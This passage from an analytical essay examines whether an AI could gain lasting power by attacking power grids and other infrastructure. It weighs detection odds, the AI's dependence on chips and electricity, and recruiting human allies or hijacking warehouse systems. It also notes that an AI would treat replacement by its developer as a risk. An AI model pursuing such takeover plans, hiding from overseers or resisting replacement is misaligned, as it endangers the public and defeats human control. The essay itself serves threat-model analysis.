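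NotPetya makes the theory harder to apply to an AI. It had the largest effect because its makers lost control of it, and Russia faced sanctions and criminal charges as a result. Those penalties would matter little to an AI, and one that didn't mind hitting the wrong targets could accept the same loss of control from the start. But it then couldn't keep the damage from reaching the companies that supplied its electricity and computers.

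### Which limits an AI could loosen

Attacks take time partly because experts are scarce and must learn how each target works. AI agents have already shortened some of this work in tests. Organisations also cause delays. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over work that could help in a crisis within hours, and that the cause is the command's design rather than the technology. Copies of an AI would not have to wait for a superior officer's approval.

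Speed helps an attacker less with staying hidden, because the risk of discovery depends partly on how many victims are looking. Suppose that each company has a 1% chance of discovering an intruder in any month. If an attacker spends three months inside 100 companies, the chance that at least one discovers the intrusion is about 95%. An AI that needed only three days would reduce this to about 10%. But if it used its speed to attack 3,000 companies in the same three days, the chance would again be about 95%.

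An AI would therefore face the same trade-off, but it could do much more first. It might also fare better than these figures suggest, because victims who discover an intruder don't always act. According to Maschmeyer, all the power companies attacked in 2015 had noticed the intrusion months earlier, and none reported it or did anything about it.

The limits on control are harder to remove. Some mistakes, such as the wrong addresses in Kyiv, came from inadequate testing. Others came from events outside the attackers' control. Days before NotPetya struck, the accounting firm sent its customers a clean update that the attackers do not seem to have expected. Better planning can allow for such surprises, but it can't stop other people from changing their own systems.

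An AI might also be more patient than a government. Maschmeyer thinks operations with high intensity and control are so slow that they are mostly useless in a crisis, but this would not be a problem for an AI with no deadline. Waiting is still risky for an AI, because its developer may replace it, owners may replace the equipment it has studied, and rival AIs may catch up. Maschmeyer (2022), replying to a critic of the theory, adds that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. By that argument, patience would only partly help an AI trying to take over the world, because its goal would be less urgent but still among the most important possible.

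Patience suits erosion, the gradual weakening of an opponent. Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option*, considers erosion the only one of three strategies of subversion that hackers can carry out; the others are manipulation and overthrow. A state gains from weakening a rival because the two compete, but an AI that relied on people for power and repairs would also be weakening its own support.

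Gartzke expects weak attackers to hold back for fear of retaliation, whereas a strong state can threaten to escalate. An AI has no cities or citizens for a victim to attack, so this fear might not restrain it in the same way, especially if its copies were scattered across unidentified servers. Such an AI would be more willing to attack, but the damage would not last any longer.

The best reply to Gartzke accepts that disruption needs physical force to produce lasting power, and proposes that people could supply it. An AI could time a blackout to coincide with someone else's war, or with a seizure of power by its human allies, so that they could exploit the confusion. Maschmeyer likewise thinks cyber operations are most useful when combined with traditional subversion by people. But the AI would first have to recruit its allies, and they would provide most of the force.

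Without allies, the AI would need to secure a lasting gain before the power came back. In a 12-hour blackout it might copy itself to new servers or move money between banks, but both need electricity and a working network. Building a factory takes far longer than 12 hours. The AI could cause the blackout in one region and work in another, but the blackout would then help only as a distraction.

### An attacker that needs the grid

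Yudkowsky has warned that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone on Earth within the same second. An essay by the research group AI Impacts replies that an AI that did so today would probably doom itself, because every copy of it runs on hardware that needs people to run the power plants and replace the parts that break. AI processors last about five to seven years, and the companies that make them depend on one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary skill exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job.

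Suppose an AI has 100,000 processors of mixed ages and each lasts six years. Without replacements, it would lose about 17,000 a year and have half left after three years. It would run out of electricity much sooner, because data centres' backup generators usually hold fuel for a few days at most.

According to the essay, the AI would have to practise making its own chips and maintaining its own grid to be sure that it could. People would notice an AI manufacturing chips much more easily than one hiding its intentions. The AI could instead force or persuade people with the right skills to keep working, but it would need the cooperation of workers in many countries.

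A reader commented below the essay that it overstates these difficulties because it doesn't consider how an AI might solve them. The criticism is fair, since an AI could, for example, stockpile processors or run fewer copies of itself to save power. These measures would give it more time, but it would still need to learn how to make new processors before the old ones failed.

AI Impacts also concedes that the argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI that did not care about surviving could still cause a catastrophe of the kind Sotala describes, but it would not gain lasting power.

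The argument is weaker for smaller attacks. A one-day blackout in a single country would leave the engineers alive and most of the world's chip factories running, so an AI with servers elsewhere could cause one without much risk to itself, but it would gain very little. An attack large enough to stop people from resisting would be more likely to cut off the AI's own supplies. For the same reason, an AI could threaten a distant city more believably than the grid that powers its servers.

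Turchin takes the danger of extinction seriously but reaches a similar conclusion in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. An AI that can't replace people needs constant electricity, which people can live without. Unless it moves to a new kind of hardware with its own energy source, it also depends on a few data centres that people could bomb, sabotage or switch off. On this account, people could use a blackout as a weapon against an AI, though they would also suffer badly.

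In Turchin's own scenario, the AI first gains power in one country by manipulating and cooperating with people, and rules through them in secret. It then builds robots that build more robots, until they can do the work of an economy about as large as the world's. It attacks other countries only after that. Turchin guesses that this buildup might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and accepts that it would be hard to hide. A year seems very short, since companies normally need several years to build a single advanced chip factory.

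### Permits, workers and allies

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that an AI could get even that far unnoticed. In a discussion of his essay at his newsletter, Understanding AI, he supposes that an AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers who can do anything people do on computers, and that it wants to build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation, as in Karnofsky's scenario. He argues that it would need a permit for a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers it hired would begin to suspect what they were making, and some would tell the government.

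A remote island would have no officials to ask questions, but the AI would need to build a port and an airport, which might take years, before it could start on the factory. Governments would notice the deliveries. The AI could instead spread the work among small secret workshops, but Lee thinks that these could produce only small arms and that a global war also requires heavy equipment.

His readers had some good replies. One pointed out that anyone with a remote job can earn money and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit, and an AI could do the same. Another described a warehouse where workers pack and ship whatever the computer lists. An AI that took over the computer could send goods anywhere, and the staff might never know. This is a better example of operation than most, because the workers and delivery companies are already in place and used to following the system's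 instructions. But the AI could only send what the warehouse had in stock, and the owner would eventually notice that customers weren't paying.

An AI could also try to attack everything except the infrastructure it needs, such as the grids that power its data centres and the factories that make its chips. Chip-making depends on suppliers in many countries, so the AI would have to spare many places and keep the damage from spreading to them. People in those places would still have electricity and working factories, which they could use to organise a response.

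Human allies could keep the power stations running for the AI, and Turchin notes that an AI could rule through people without any robots. This would satisfy the fourth premise as long as the allies obeyed. But they would use the same electricity, water and hospitals as everyone else, so an AI that attacked those services would give its supporters a reason to leave.

An AI's remaining option is to wait for better robots. The dependence argument would be much weaker if robots could repair power lines, replace servers and make chips without human help. Lee wants people to keep AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure. One of his readers went further and proposed banning robots with human-like dexterity, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another suggested allowing repair robots only under an on-site operator, who could control up to ten of them. The first reader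 replied that inspectors could check a robot's dexterity more easily than whether it had a wireless internet connection.

An AI that chose to wait would have little reason to attack infrastructure in the meantime. Owners might buy the robots and put AI in charge of them to save money, as MIRI's essay predicts they will do with power grids. A blackout that people traced to an AI would make owners less likely to do so.
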